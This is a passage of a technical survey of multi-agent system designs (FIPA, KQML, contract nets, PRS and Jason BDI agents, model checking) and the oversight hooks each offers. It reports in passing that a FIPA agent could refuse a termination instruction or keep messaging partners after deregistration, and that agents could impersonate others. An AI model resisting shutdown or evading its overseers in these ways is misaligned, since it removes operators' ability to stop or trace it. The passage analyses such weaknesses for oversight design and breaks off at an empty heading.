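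Under FIPA, an operator could suspend a mail agent that was behaving oddly, investigate, and then resume it with its incoming messages intact. This was an improvement on OAA, where the operator's main option was to shut an agent down. But like OAA's halt message, suspension applied to the whole agent and not to a single request.

Platforms differed in how well they could enforce these powers. Poslad and Calisti, in *Towards improved trust and security in FIPA agent platforms*, note that an agent might refuse an instruction to terminate. Some platforms let the management system call the agent's termination code directly. On others it could only remove the agent's details, which made the agent practically invisible. But FIPA let agents exchange messages directly by any means they supported, so an agent that had lost its registration could still have contacted partners whose addresses it knew.

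JADE, a toolkit for building agents in Java, implements this design. It includes a standard Directory Facilitator and functions for communicating with the management system. FIPA later became a standards committee of the IEEE Computer Society.

### Call, bid and award

With a directory, the requester chooses from descriptions that providers wrote in advance. In the contract net, a protocol developed by Smith and Davis, providers bid for a particular job. In the version that FIPA (2002) standardised, an initiator sends agents a call for proposals that states the task, its conditions and a deadline. Each agent that responds either refuses or makes a proposal, which can include a price or a completion time. After the deadline, the initiator accepts one, several or none of the proposals and rejects the rest.

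Suppose the manager's agent needs to tell the colleague about the moved meeting and calls for proposals from five agents (*m* = 5). Four respond before the deadline (*n* = 4). The fax agent refuses (*i* = 1), and the mail, phone and pager agents each offer a price and a delivery time (*j* = 3). The manager's agent accepts the phone agent's offer (*l* = 1) and rejects the other two (*k* = 2). If the fifth agent makes an offer late, the manager's agent automatically rejects it and gives lateness as the reason.

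A log of this exchange lists the candidates, what each one offered and which ones declined. It does not show how the initiator weighed price against speed, because FIPA leaves the evaluation to the initiator. If the developer has published a rule, such as "take the cheapest offer that arrives before 3:00", an auditor can apply it to the logged bids and check the award. In an LLM agent's bare tool-calling loop, any comparison of candidates happens inside the model.

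The protocol also has a natural place for human approval. The bidders are already waiting for a decision, so a developer could have the initiator show the bids to a person before it accepts one, without changing the bidding agents. FIPA did not require this step.

Proposals are binding, so a bidder whose proposal is accepted is committed to doing the task and must later report completion or failure. The initiator can send a `cancel` message at any point, but FIPA interprets this roughly as a loss of interest, after which the two sides should end the job in a way acceptable to both. The bidder may also reply that the cancellation failed. An overseer therefore can't treat a `cancel` message as proof that a phone call won't take place.

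Every message in the exchange carries the same conversation identifier, although an initiator may use a different one for each bidder. If the phone agent needs another agent to turn the text into speech, it starts a new interaction with a new identifier. FIPA explicitly left nested protocols to developers. OAA's library usually copied its context label across such handovers, so the older system provided a better audit trail in this respect.

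### Who vouches for an advertisement?

An overseer who reads a directory entry learns what an agent's developer chose to publish. FIPA acknowledges that the Directory Facilitator cannot guarantee the accuracy of its entries, because the Facilitator doesn't restrict what agents register. An agent could advertise that it sends mail even if it can't. It could also bid for mail jobs. Its bids would be binding, but the contract net has no penalty for failing to do the work.

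Poslad and Calisti found that FIPA's trust arrangements were easy to exploit. FIPA did not require agents to prove their identities, so one agent could pose as another, most easily just after the other had crashed. A malicious provider could register an enormous description to use up the directory's storage and slow its searches. No rule required directories to treat rival providers fairly, so a directory might always favour whichever had registered first. FIPA had published a security model in 1998 that covered encryption and authentication, but nobody reported using it in a FIPA-based system, and FIPA later declared it obsolete.

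Wong and Sycara (1999), in *Adding Security and Trust to Multi-Agent Systems*, separate the trust that an agent will behave properly from the trust that it represents the person it claims to represent. To encourage proper behavior, they would make the people who deploy agents liable for what the agents do. To confirm whom an agent represents, they would require it to prove that it knows a secret known only to the person who delegated to it.

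According to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Secure Agent Name Server*, malicious agents might remove competitors from a matchmaker's list, eavesdrop on private messages or impersonate others, including their own human principals. The institute proposed that deployers register each agent before it joins. The agent gets a pair of cryptographic keys, and a certification authority confirms that the keys belong to it. The agent must then present signatures and certificates in all its dealings with matchmakers and name servers, so a matchmaker can check that a request to withdraw an advertisement comes from the agent that placed it.

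A certificate of this kind shows who is answerable for an agent, but not whether the agent can do what it advertises. Liability deters a deployer only if someone notices the failure and can trace it. *On Security in Open Multi-Agent Systems* argues that agents in an open system must also deal with strangers whose true identities may be uninformative. It proposes basing trust on an agent's credentials, other agents' beliefs about it and explicit security policies. Trust could then take ability into account, for instance through a credential from someone who had tested the mail service, but somebody would have to run the test and repeat it when the agent changed.

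### Singh's objection and public commitments

Singh objected in 1998 that agents from different vendors, or even different research projects, still could not communicate, partly because each group interpreted the basic messages in its own way. FIPA hoped to prevent this by formally defining messages in terms of what agents believed and intended. It adapted the definitions from Arcol, a language developed at France Télécom. In Arcol, if agent Avi informs agent Bob that it is raining, Avi must believe it is raining, must intend Bob to believe it, and must not think Bob already believes it.

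Singh argued that a standard is useless unless someone can test whether an agent complies with it, and that nobody could test this one. Most practical agents had no data structure called "beliefs" in which a tester could look for an entry such as "raining", and two agents with identical entries might still act differently because the rest of their code differed. Without an agreed structure, a tester could attribute any belief to an agent, so compliance would depend on what its designer had written in the documentation.

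The definitions also ruled out legitimate messages. At the end of a negotiation, Avi may want to confirm a price of five dollars that Bob has already accepted. Arcol would forbid the message, because Avi knows that Bob already believes the price is five dollars. Arcol also assumed that agents were sincere, which made it unsuitable for bargaining, where agents might well be insincere.

The objection is weaker when an agent actually runs on a stored list of beliefs and the overseer can inspect both that list and the program that uses it. It applies fully to an outside company's agent, whose code the overseer will probably never see.

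Singh proposed defining messages by public commitments instead. An agent would join a "society" in a role, such as buyer or seller, and take on that role's obligations. In his example, a seller must answer requests for quotes, quote the same price to every buyer within a given period, and honour a quote if the buyer responds in time. A buyer who agrees to a price must make a payment that clears. Agents could alter or cancel commitments only as further rules allowed. A tester could check compliance from the agents' communications, and vendors could keep their code secret.

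The rule about equal quotes replaces a requirement that no one can observe, that the seller be sincere, with one that an observer can check by comparing messages. A broker that relayed all the quotes could make the comparison, but a matchmaker would have only the original advertisement, and each buyer would have only its own quote. The check also comes after the seller has sent the quotes, and it would not catch a seller that charged everyone the same inflated price.

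Singh presented this as work in progress. He acknowledged that purely behavioural definitions might be too limited to describe agents with complex internal states, and was investigating a mixture of the two approaches. He thought FIPA's interaction protocols more promising than its definitions of single messages. The contract net already contains something close to a public commitment, since a bid is accepted by a message that both parties can keep and show to a third party.

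### KQML and FIPA on the seven hooks

Compared with OAA, the two standards gave outsiders less influence over routing, and FIPA gave them more over whether an agent ran at all.

| Hook | KQML | FIPA |
|---|---|---|
| Capability declaration | Readable if the agent advertised to a facilitator; nobody checked it | Readable by searching the directory; nobody checked it |
| Readable request | Yes, but a reader had to know the content language | Yes, with the same limitation |
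| Routing choice | The facilitator chose under `broker` and `recruit`, the requester after `recommend` | The requester chose. A contract net showed the bids but not the rule for choosing |
| Plan or subgoals | No | No |
| Record of commitments | No general record, though a server had to keep track of subscriptions | Accepted bids, if someone kept the messages |
| Permission, refusal and interruption | An agent could reply `sorry`; a broker could hold a request if its developer added that step | Explicit refusals and cancellations, and the power to suspend or destroy an agent |
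| Trace of who did what | Messages could carry identifiers and notes from intermediaries | A required conversation identifier, which did not extend to subcontracts |

The row for plans is empty because neither standard covered an agent's internal workings. FIPA's management specification explicitly leaves internal design out of its scope. A contractor that won the job of reaching the colleague could have looked up her calendar, called her home or woken her at midnight without having to disclose any of those steps in its advertisement or bid.

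## The Procedural Reasoning System and later BDI agents

KQML and FIPA left an agent's inner workings to each developer, whereas belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents follow a design for them. A fixed program, the interpreter, uses known rules to select and execute plans based on the agent's stored beliefs, goals and adopted plans. Someone who knows the rules and can read the stored data can often predict the agent's next action.

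### Intention as a limit on deliberation

The design draws on the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in the 1980s that intentions are more than a combination of beliefs and desires. A woman may want both to visit her sister on Saturday and to finish a report that day. Once she intends to make the visit, she treats the question as settled and starts working out how to get there. If someone invites her to lunch across town, she declines because it conflicts with the visit, without reconsidering how to spend the day.

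On this account, an intention raises some questions (train or car?) and closes others. It is usually a partial plan, which the person fills in as the time approaches. *Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the theory into a high-level design for an artificial agent with limited time and computing power, in a world that may change while it deliberates. A major role of the agent's plans is to limit how much more reasoning it has to do. A quick filter discards options that conflict with existing plans, and an override lets the agent reconsider when an option looks important enough.

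Bratman and his colleagues wanted to save computation, but commitment also helps an overseer. If an agent normally sticks to its plan, the overseer can use the plan to predict fairly well what the agent will do five steps later, which is much harder when the agent weighs all its options again at every step.

### The Procedural Reasoning System

SRI International, which also developed the Open Agent Architecture, built the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) in the 1980s. *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) describes how PRS controlled a mobile robot named Flakey. In the paper's scenario, the robot is an astronaut's assistant on a space station and is on its way to fetch a wrench when it notices a warning light for one of the station's jets. It puts the errand aside, diagnoses and corrects the fault, and then goes back for the wrench.

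Most planning programs of the time worked out a complete plan before acting. Georgeff and Lansky objected that this could take too long, and that an agent often learns what it needs to know only along the way. A driver going to the airport, for example, cannot decide in advance when to change lanes. PRS instead chooses among procedures that people have already written, and leaves the details of later steps open until it reaches them.

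Georgeff and Ingrand (1989), in *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System*, list the parts of PRS:

- a database of beliefs, such as the position of a valve
- a set of current goals, which may be to achieve a condition, maintain it or test for it
- a plan library, in which each plan has a condition for using it and a body that sets out its steps
- an intention structure, which holds the plans that the agent has adopted and the order in which it should work on them
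- the interpreter

Most steps in a plan are subgoals, not commands. When the interpreter reaches the step "valve closed", for example, it finds another plan for closing the valve, or moves on if the valve is already closed. An intention therefore consists of an initial plan and the further plans the agent is using to carry it out.

An intention can be active, suspended, or suspended until a stated condition becomes true, so an operator who opens the intention structure can see that a task is waiting and what it is waiting for.

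### Diagnosing faults on the space shuttle

The main test of PRS was on the space shuttle's Reaction Control System, a set of small thrusters that turn the craft. Astronauts handled its faults by following written malfunction procedures. *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning* describes how Georgeff and Ingrand turned these procedures into plans. The application had more than 100 plans and 1,000 facts about the thrusters. Two copies of PRS divided the work. One held the malfunction procedures and worked only with pressures and valve positions, while the other handled the sensors, switches and indicators.

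Suppose the first copy has a goal to close a valve. It sends a request to the second, which asks an astronaut to move a switch and then waits for an indicator to confirm the new position. While the valve moves, which takes about two seconds, the indicator first doesn't match the switch and then shows a striped pattern. Either can indicate a fault, and each triggers its own plan, so the second copy now has three intentions: to answer the request, to check the mismatch and to monitor the striped pattern. The third intention is suspended until the switch and indicator match or ten seconds pass. If the striped pattern is still there, it warns the astronaut. Otherwise it disappears from the intention structure.

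A longer procedure deals with a failed pressure regulator. When the pressure in a propellant tank rises above 300 pounds per square inch (psi), the plan shuts off both regulators, identifies which one failed and opens the valve to the other. The astronaut should then give the shuttle's computers control of that valve, but the computers would close it again if the pressure were still above 300 psi. The plan therefore suspends itself until the pressure falls, and PRS continues with other tasks. During the wait, the intention structure contains the unfinished step and the condition that will restart it.

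Georgeff and Ingrand thought such a system should be able to display the procedures it intended to execute and explain its proposals in terms familiar to astronauts. The astronaut could also easily refuse a proposal, because the software could only ask for a switch to be moved.

They tested PRS on a simulator they had built, where it detected and recovered from most of the possible faults, including leaks, failed jets and faulty sensors. They called this a severe and positive test, but said that critical research problems had to be solved before anyone could rely on PRS in space. The tests measured how PRS handled thruster faults but not how often an astronaut would notice a fault in PRS itself.

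### One cycle of the interpreter

In 1996 Anand Rao, who had worked with Georgeff on the theory of BDI agents, reduced systems like PRS to a small logic-based language called AgentSpeak. Jason, a platform for building agents, runs an extended version of it. Developers still maintain Jason, and version 3.3 (2024) can run thousands of agents at once.

Here is a Jason program for the manager's message about the meeting. It has two plans for one goal and a third plan for recovering from failure.

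```
phone(colleague, "555-0142").
address(colleague, "colleague@example.com").

!tell(colleague, "The meeting is now at 4:00").

@by_phone
+!tell(P, Msg) : phone(P, N) & not tried(phone, P)
   <- +tried(phone, P);
      call(N, Msg).

@by_mail
+!tell(P, Msg) : address(P, A) & not tried(mail, P)
   <- +tried(mail, P);
      send_mail(A, Msg).

@recover
-!tell(P, Msg) : address(P, _) & not tried(mail, P)
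   <- !tell(P, Msg).
```

The first two lines are beliefs, and the line starting with `!` is the agent's initial goal. Each plan has a trigger, then a colon and a condition (its "context"), then an arrow and the steps. The trigger `+!tell` means the agent has acquired the goal, and `-!tell` means an attempt at it has failed. Capitalised names are variables, as in OAA. The step `+tried(phone, P)` adds a belief, while `call` and `send_mail` are actions that other software performs.

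The interpreter goes through the same steps over and over. At each one there is something that an overseer could read or alter.

| Step | In the example | What an overseer could read | What an overseer could alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick an event, by default the oldest | The new goal `tell` | The queue of events | Remove the event |
| Find the relevant plans, whose triggers match it | `by_phone` and `by_mail` | The plan library | Add or delete a plan |
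| Keep the applicable plans, whose contexts are true | Both | The agent's beliefs | Correct a belief. Without the phone number, only `by_mail` is left |
| Select one, by default the first in the program | `by_phone` | The selection rule | Reorder the plans or replace the rule |
| Put it on an intention stack | `by_phone`, with the name and number filled in | The steps still to come | Suspend or drop the intention |
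| Execute one step of one intention | Record the attempt. The call comes in a later cycle | The action and its arguments | Block the action in the software that performs it |

The interpreter works directly from these data, so an operator can prevent the call by dropping the intention first. This design provides a hook on commitments, which OAA offered only for triggers, and a hook on plans, which KQML and FIPA lacked.

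Somebody still has to build the screen or program that uses this access, and a person can't follow a cycle that takes a few milliseconds. Jason partly solves the speed problem. Its agents normally run at their own pace, but in synchronous mode each agent waits after a cycle until the others have finished theirs, and in debugging mode the agents wait until the user clicks a button. That is practical for finding a bug, but for everyday use an overseer would more likely write a program that watches for a few kinds of action and stops only those.

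### When a plan fails

Suppose that nobody answers the phone. The run then goes as follows:

1. The interpreter adopts `by_phone` and carries out its first step, which stores the belief `tried(phone, colleague)`.
2. It executes `call`. The phone software reports that the call failed.
3. The interpreter stops `by_phone` and creates the event `-!tell`. The plan `recover` matches this event, and its context is true, because the agent has an address and hasn't tried mail. Its only step sets the original goal again.
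4. Both of the plans for `tell` are relevant again, but `by_phone` is no longer applicable, because the agent now believes that it has tried the phone. The interpreter adopts `by_mail` and sends the message.

While the agent sends the mail, `by_mail` is on top of `recover` in the intention stack, so an overseer can see that the agent is writing because an earlier attempt failed. The stored belief shows which attempt it was. This explanation is more reliable than the reasons HuggingGPT gave for its choice of models, because the interpreter used the belief to choose mail and would have phoned again without it.

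If the mail fails too, the context of `recover` is false and the goal fails. If a programmer left that context out, the agent would keep setting itself a goal that it had no plan left to achieve.

Bordini and Hübner's *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak* formally defines this way of handling failure, which it describes as unique to Jason. The method lets the programmer decide what happens after each kind of failure. PRS instead had a standard policy built into its interpreter, which tried every applicable plan for a goal exactly once. As Georgeff and Ingrand explain, an agent seldom knows enough to tell whether a second try would succeed, and an agent that keeps retrying may never stop. PRS also didn't go back and achieve earlier subgoals in a different way, because it had already acted on its choices and couldn't undo them like a program that only searches for a plan.

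Under either policy, someone who has the program can work out in advance which attempts may follow a failure. As with OAA, though, they can't work out whether the reports of success and failure will be true.

### How soon the agent notices a change

PRS looks for new events after every basic action, and Georgeff and Ingrand derived a limit on how long an event could go unnoticed. Let *p* be the longest time that a basic action can take, *n* the largest number of events per second, and *t* the longest time needed to find the applicable plans for one event. During a delay of *R* seconds, up to *nR* events arrive and take up to *nRt* seconds to process. The delay is therefore at most *R* = *p* + *nRt*, which gives

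*R* = *p* / (1 − *nt*), provided that *nt* < 1.

If actions take up to 0.1 seconds, matching takes up to 0.05 seconds and at most four events arrive per second, the agent notices each event within 0.1 / (1 − 4 × 0.05) = 0.125 seconds. With more than 20 events per second, it could fall behind, and there would be no guaranteed limit on how long it takes to notice an event.

An operator's instruction to stop could be one of these events, but the limit covers only noticing it. To obey, the agent also needs a plan for such an instruction, and the interpreter has to put that plan ahead of its other work. In Jason, a programmer can mark a plan as "atomic" to keep it and another plan from interfering with each other's data. No other intention can then run until the atomic plan finishes, and its subgoals become atomic as well, so the programmer may unintentionally delay a plan for stopping the agent.

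### Plans that choose among plans

Taking the first applicable plan in the program is a crude rule. PRS lets developers improve on it with metalevel plans, which are about the agent's own beliefs, goals and intentions. These plans have the same format as other plans, and the same interpreter runs them. They are typically triggered when several plans are applicable, a goal fails or a suspended intention becomes active again. If no metalevel plan applies, the interpreter falls back on its fixed rules.

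Georgeff and Ingrand give an example from the shuttle in which the order of two tasks matters. A pressure sensor on a tank sticks at 170 psi, although the real pressure is a normal 245 psi. The low reading sets off an alarm, and the copy of PRS with the malfunction procedures requests the tank's pressure from the other copy. The other copy has meanwhile detected that the tank's two sensors disagree, so it has to both answer the request and investigate the disagreement. If it answered first, it would average the two readings and wrongly report about 207 psi.

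To prevent this, Georgeff and Ingrand labelled certain plans as safety handlers and wrote a metalevel plan that ran whenever more than one plan was applicable and put the safety handlers ahead of all others. The second copy therefore identified the bad sensor first, ignored it and reported 245 psi, and the first copy concluded that the alarm was false.

Anyone who reads this one rule knows how PRS will settle many conflicts, including some its developers never thought of. An overseer could also add a rule, such as one that postpones all outgoing mail while a complaint is under investigation. OAA's meta-agents gave similar advice on which agent should get a request, whereas metalevel plans guide choices within a single agent.

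The rule depends on developers labeling plans correctly. A routine plan marked as a safety handler goes to the front of the queue with the other safety handlers. Metalevel plans can also carry out long chains of deduction or rearrange the agent's intentions, so a more sophisticated one may choose better but be harder to predict. They also take time to run, and Georgeff and Ingrand point out that PRS becomes "cautious" if its metalevel plans run often and "bold" if they rarely run.

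### Three commitment strategies

An agent that never gives up an intention may waste effort or do harm, and one that gives up too easily gets nothing done. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) defines three strategies for when to drop an intention, using a logic in which the future branches. In the formulas, φ is a condition such as "the colleague knows the new time", and BEL, GOAL and INTEND mark what the agent believes, has as a goal and intends. "Inevitable" means on every branch of the future, and "optional" means on at least one. The symbol ◇ means "eventually", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". "A U B" means that A holds until B does, or forever if B never does.

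A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has achieved it:

```
INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) →
   inevitable ( INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U BEL(φ) )
```

A single-minded agent may also drop the intention when it no longer believes that success is possible:

```
INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) →
   inevitable ( INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ)) )
```

An open-minded agent keeps the intention only as long as φ remains one of its goals:

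```
INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) →
   inevitable ( INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ)) )
```

Suppose the colleague can't be reached because she is on a flight that lands after the meeting. A single-minded agent that learns this stops trying, but a blind one carries on. If the manager instead cancels the meeting and deletes the goal, an open-minded agent stops, even though it could still have reached her. An open-minded agent would also stop in the flight case, because Rao and Georgeff require an agent to believe that its goals are achievable. The same requirement means that a blind agent must believe success is possible for as long as it has the intention, so it cannot accept the news about the flight.

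The strategies also differ in how an overseer can stop the agent. A blind agent stops only when it believes that it has succeeded, so the overseer will usually have to give it false information. A single-minded agent will also stop if it learns that success is impossible. Only an open-minded agent lets an overseer stop it by withdrawing the goal, without changing its beliefs about the world. Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. A manager could cancel such an agent's errand, but couldn't get it to switch from phone to mail while it still believed that the phone would work.

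Rao and Georgeff prove that a blind agent will eventually believe it has achieved what it intends, using a further axiom that no agent keeps an intention forever. To prove that the agent will succeed, they must also assume that its beliefs are true, including those about the future, and they accept that real agents can rarely meet this standard. They also admit that the result holds whether or not the agent ever acts on its intentions. A later theorem avoids this problem for single-minded agents that perform only intended actions and don't lose relevant beliefs as they act.

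Working systems use rougher tests. According to Georgeff and Ingrand, PRS could rarely prove that a goal was impossible, so by default it gave up once every applicable plan had failed. Jason has commands for ending a goal from outside the plan that pursues it. One of them, `succeed_goal`, makes the agent drop the goal and everything it is doing to achieve it, then continue with the plan that needed it. Suppose the manager meets the colleague in the corridor and tells her the news. If a developer has provided a button that runs this command, the manager can press it, and the agent will stop phoning and move on to its next task, such as booking a new room.

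### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

None of these definitions specifies how often an agent should stop to check whether its plan is still good. Researchers studied this question in the Tileworld, which *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes as a simulated robot in a simulated world that changes unpredictably. The robot moves around a grid with obstacles and scores points by filling holes with tiles. Holes appear and disappear as it works. The experimenter can adjust both the robot and the world, for instance by making the holes disappear sooner.

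In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified version of Tileworld without tiles, in which the agent scored by reaching a hole before it vanished. They compared bold agents, which finished their current plan before making a new one, with cautious agents, which reconsidered after every step. They varied how long planning took and how fast the world changed relative to the agent. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the total value of the holes that had appeared.

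Caution slows an agent down, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a hole is 12 steps away, each step takes one unit of time and each round of planning takes two. A bold agent, which plans only once, arrives after 2 + 12 = 14 units. A cautious agent, which plans before every step, takes 12 × (2 + 1) = 36. If the hole lasts for 30 units, only the bold agent gets there in time. But if it vanishes after five, the bold agent still walks to the empty square, while the cautious one notices at its next step and heads for another hole.

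In the experiments, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent much of their time confirming plans that were still good. The bold agents' advantage shrank as the world changed faster, and cautious agents could overtake them if planning took little time. Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that kept to their plans but responded to particular events. Agents that dropped a plan as soon as its target disappeared did clearly better than agents that ignored all changes. Later experiments in the Tileworld replicated and extended these results, and confirmed that the value of commitment depends heavily on the environment.

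Nobody supervised these agents, and a grid with a single kind of task is very different from an office. Still, consulting a person resembles a time-consuming round of planning. If an agent asks the manager for approval before every step, she may spend more time on the message than if she had made the call herself, and the meeting may have started by the time she has approved everything. The results suggest that it is better to let the agent follow its plan and reconsider only after a few chosen events, such as a change in the colleague's calendar, though this works only if somebody can identify those events beforehand.

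### The limits of a plan library

A BDI agent of this kind can use only the plans that someone has written into its library. Like the contact table and the expert systems, it fails on requests that its programmer did not foresee, such as the manager's wish to break the news gently. The basic design also cannot learn new plans from experience.

For the shuttle, malfunction manuals already set out what to do, and mission controllers who knew the thrusters wrote the plans. Georgeff and Ingrand remarked on how little planning PRS needed when it had a rich store of procedures. Rao and Georgeff (1995) name air traffic control, telecommunications networks, business processes and medical services among the other areas where they hoped agents would help, and these also have many experts and established procedures. An office assistant that should handle any request its user thinks of has no such manual.

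The interpreter checks whether a plan's context is true now, but it doesn't simulate the plan to predict what will happen. The program above would phone the colleague at three in the morning, because its author didn't include a condition about the time. A plan can also use up something that a later step needs, or take an action that the agent can't reverse, and the interpreter will detect the problem only when the later step fails.

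The same restriction makes the library useful to an overseer as a list of everything the agent knows how to do. If no plan contains the action `delete_file`, the agent won't delete files unless one of its other actions does so without the plan showing it. An LLM agent with command-line access has no comparable list. Developers can now have an LLM write the missing plans, which makes a library much easier to extend, but the overseer then has to read plans that no expert wrote.

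Even a small plan library can produce more runs than anyone could read, because each subgoal may have several plans, each plan may fail at any step, and the steps of different intentions can interleave. A person can easily follow the three plans above by hand, but not a hundred plans for a spacecraft, so developers turned to testing and to model checking, in which a program systematically explores the agent's possible runs.

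## Testing and proving what a BDI agent will do

Testers usually gain confidence in a program by running it many times and looking for mistakes. Because a BDI agent's plans are readable, they can also calculate how many different runs are possible. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) did this calculation in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* and got numbers so large that they judged testing a whole agent infeasible.

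### Counting runs by hand

Their starting point is the goal-plan tree, a diagram of the ways an agent can pursue a goal. Each goal branches into the plans that could achieve it, only one of which has to succeed. Each plan branches into its actions and subgoals, which must all succeed for the plan to work.

Suppose an agent has the goal of telling the colleague about the moved meeting and two plans with one action each, to phone her or to mail her. Either action can work or fail. If the agent gives up after one failed plan, there are four possible runs: the call works, the call fails, the mail works or the mail fails. Most BDI platforms instead try another plan after a failure, which gives six:

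- The call works.
- The mail works.
- The call fails, then the mail works.
- The mail fails, then the call works.
- The call fails, then the mail fails.
- The mail fails, then the call fails.

The count includes both orders because a plan that doesn't apply at first may apply later. An agent that always phones first has fewer runs.

The gap grows quickly once plans have subgoals. Suppose the agent has a written plan and a spoken plan, and in each one it checks the colleague's calendar, contacts her and records the contact. Contacting her is a subgoal with two plans of its own, which are mail or chat in the written plan and desk phone or mobile in the spoken one.

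Without failure handling, each main plan can succeed in two ways, one for each channel. It can fail in five ways: the calendar check fails (one), the chosen channel fails (two), or the channel works but the recording fails (two). With two main plans, that makes 4 successful runs and 10 failed ones.

With failure handling, each subgoal works like the small tree above, so it can succeed in four ways and fail in two. A main plan can then succeed in 4 ways and fail in 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. The agent may start with either main plan and fall back on the other:

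- successful runs: (2 × 4) + (2 × 7 × 4) = 64
- failed runs: 2 × 7 × 7 = 98

The total rises from 14 to 162. Winikoff and Cranefield built trees of both shapes in JACK, an industrial BDI platform, and JACK produced exactly 6 and 162 runs.

More generally, suppose a goal has *j* plans, each of which can succeed in *b* ways and fail in *a* ways. The agent picks one of the *j* plans, which either succeeds or leaves the agent with *j* − 1 others to try. The number of successful runs is therefore *S<sub>j</sub>* = *j*(*b* + *a* *S*<sub>*j*−1</sub>), starting from *S*<sub>0</sub> = 0. The number of failed runs is *j*! × *a<sup>j</sup>*, because all *j* plans must fail, and they can be tried in any order.

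### Realistic trees

Winikoff and Cranefield applied these formulas to larger trees, including one from a business-process application at the carmaker Daimler. The totals below combine successful and failed runs.

| Tree | Runs without failure handling | Runs with failure handling |
|---|---|---|
| Three levels of goals, two plans per goal, two subgoals per plan (62 actions) | 742 | 2.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
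| Three levels of goals, three plans per goal, three subgoals per plan (363 actions) | 7.9 million | 3.6 × 10<sup>107</sup> |
| Daimler, 57 goals, if each plan has one action | 1.1 million | 1.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Daimler, 57 goals, if each plan has four actions | 3.5 million | 1.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

At a thousand tests per second, it would take almost 800 years to try every run of the first tree. The Daimler figures are probably too low, since the real plans were more complicated than a short list of actions. The Daimler system's developers had trouble with only ten scenarios. They reported that one of the big challenges in testing was finding context conditions that gave the right behaviour in all of them.

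Developers could shrink the tree by switching off failure handling, but that would remove much of the reason for using a BDI agent. If each action has a 5% chance of failing, the main goal in a tree like the one in the second row fails 72% of the time without failure handling and 0.81% of the time with it.

An agent can also achieve its goal by behaving incorrectly. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of a traffic agent that turns every light at a junction green. Testers therefore need a description of correct behaviour as well as a report that the agent achieved its goal.

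### How many tests are enough?

These figures apply if a tester must try every possible run, a standard known as "all paths". A weaker standard, "all edges", requires only that the tests take each branch of the program at least once. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, repeated the analysis with this standard and found that the first tree in the table needs 141 tests and the second needs 6,391. Both numbers are practical, and switching off failure handling would not reduce them much.

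The choice between the standards depends on how much an agent's history affects what it does next. Winikoff and Cranefield defend "all paths" by arguing that a failed plan has already changed something, so pursuing the goal after it may differ from pursuing the goal afresh. Suppose the spoken plan marks the colleague as contacted before the call connects, and the line then drops. If the written plan skips anyone marked as contacted, she never gets the message. One test with a dropped call and another with a successful mail could cover both branches without revealing the fault. Winikoff accepts that "all edges" is generally seen as a minimum, so 141 tests would be a reasonable start but weak grounds for trusting the agent with anything dangerous.

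Ordinary programs also have many paths, so a BDI agent should be compared with a conventional program of the same size. A conventional program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about 7 billion paths, several thousand times fewer than the BDI tree with 62 actions. The difference is much smaller under the "all edges" criterion, where a conventional program with a typical amount of error handling needs up to 122 tests and the BDI agent needs up to 141. For one of the four trees that Winikoff compared, the conventional program could need more tests than the agent.

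Researchers are still looking for better ways to choose and run tests, as in *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026).

### Searching every run with a model checker

A model checker searches all of a program's possible runs for a violation of a stated rule. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues describe one that runs the program's actual code in a controlled environment and tests the rule at every step. Wherever two or more things could happen next, it explores each one. If the rule fails anywhere, the checker reports an error. If it completes the search without finding a violation, it has proved that the rule holds for all the inputs it considered.

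Model checking can take far less work than running every test separately. When two runs reach the same state, the same things can happen next in both, so the checker needs to explore what follows only once.

Webster and colleagues checked an agent that controlled a simulated uncrewed aircraft. One of the UK's Rules of the Air forbids an aircraft to taxi without permission from the aerodrome or air traffic control. They expressed it as:

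```
□ ( B taxying → B taxiClearanceGiven )
```

The symbol □ means "at every point in the run", B means "the agent believes", and the arrow means "implies". So whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it must also believe that it has clearance. The checker can test this because both beliefs are entries in a store it can read. The team wrote 23 such properties, some from the Rules of the Air and others from interviews about what a competent pilot would do. An early version of the agent violated one, so the team traced and corrected the error and ran the check again.

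*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) replaces the outside world with a stand-in that can give the agent any combination of the sensor reports under consideration each time the agent acts. The checker explores every combination. Some combinations make little sense, such as a driver braking and accelerating at once, but a broken sensor might report them.

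They also give the size and time of their checks, for an agent that moves a satellite into formation. On a 2.8 GHz laptop:

- With no thruster faults, the checker proved in 10 seconds, over 33 states, that the satellite would eventually believe it was holding its position, provided that its route planning and manoeuvres worked.
- With possible faults in any of three thrusters, it took 1 hour 18 minutes and 16,609 states to prove a weaker result: if planning worked, the satellite would eventually believe either that it was in position or that it had a broken thruster.
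- To prove that the satellite would recover from a fault and reach its position, the team had to limit faults to one thruster. That check took about 7 minutes and 2,890 states. With all three thrusters, the problem became too large to set up in a reasonable time.

The team had already tested this agent in simulation and on physical equipment, with a "gremlin" program that inserted faults. Model checking still found cases that the tests had missed, such as a thruster that reported a fault again after the agent had repaired it. The team added plans to handle these cases. This is good evidence that exhaustive search finds real mistakes, though in a fairly small program.

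Dennis and colleagues called their own method "very slow", and a year later Winikoff and Cranefield thought formal proof was not yet ready for agents of industrial size. Runtime verification, the subject of *RV4JaCa* (2022), takes less computation because a monitor checks only the agent's actual run against a rule. It can't show whether the agent would follow the rule in other runs.

### A proof about choices

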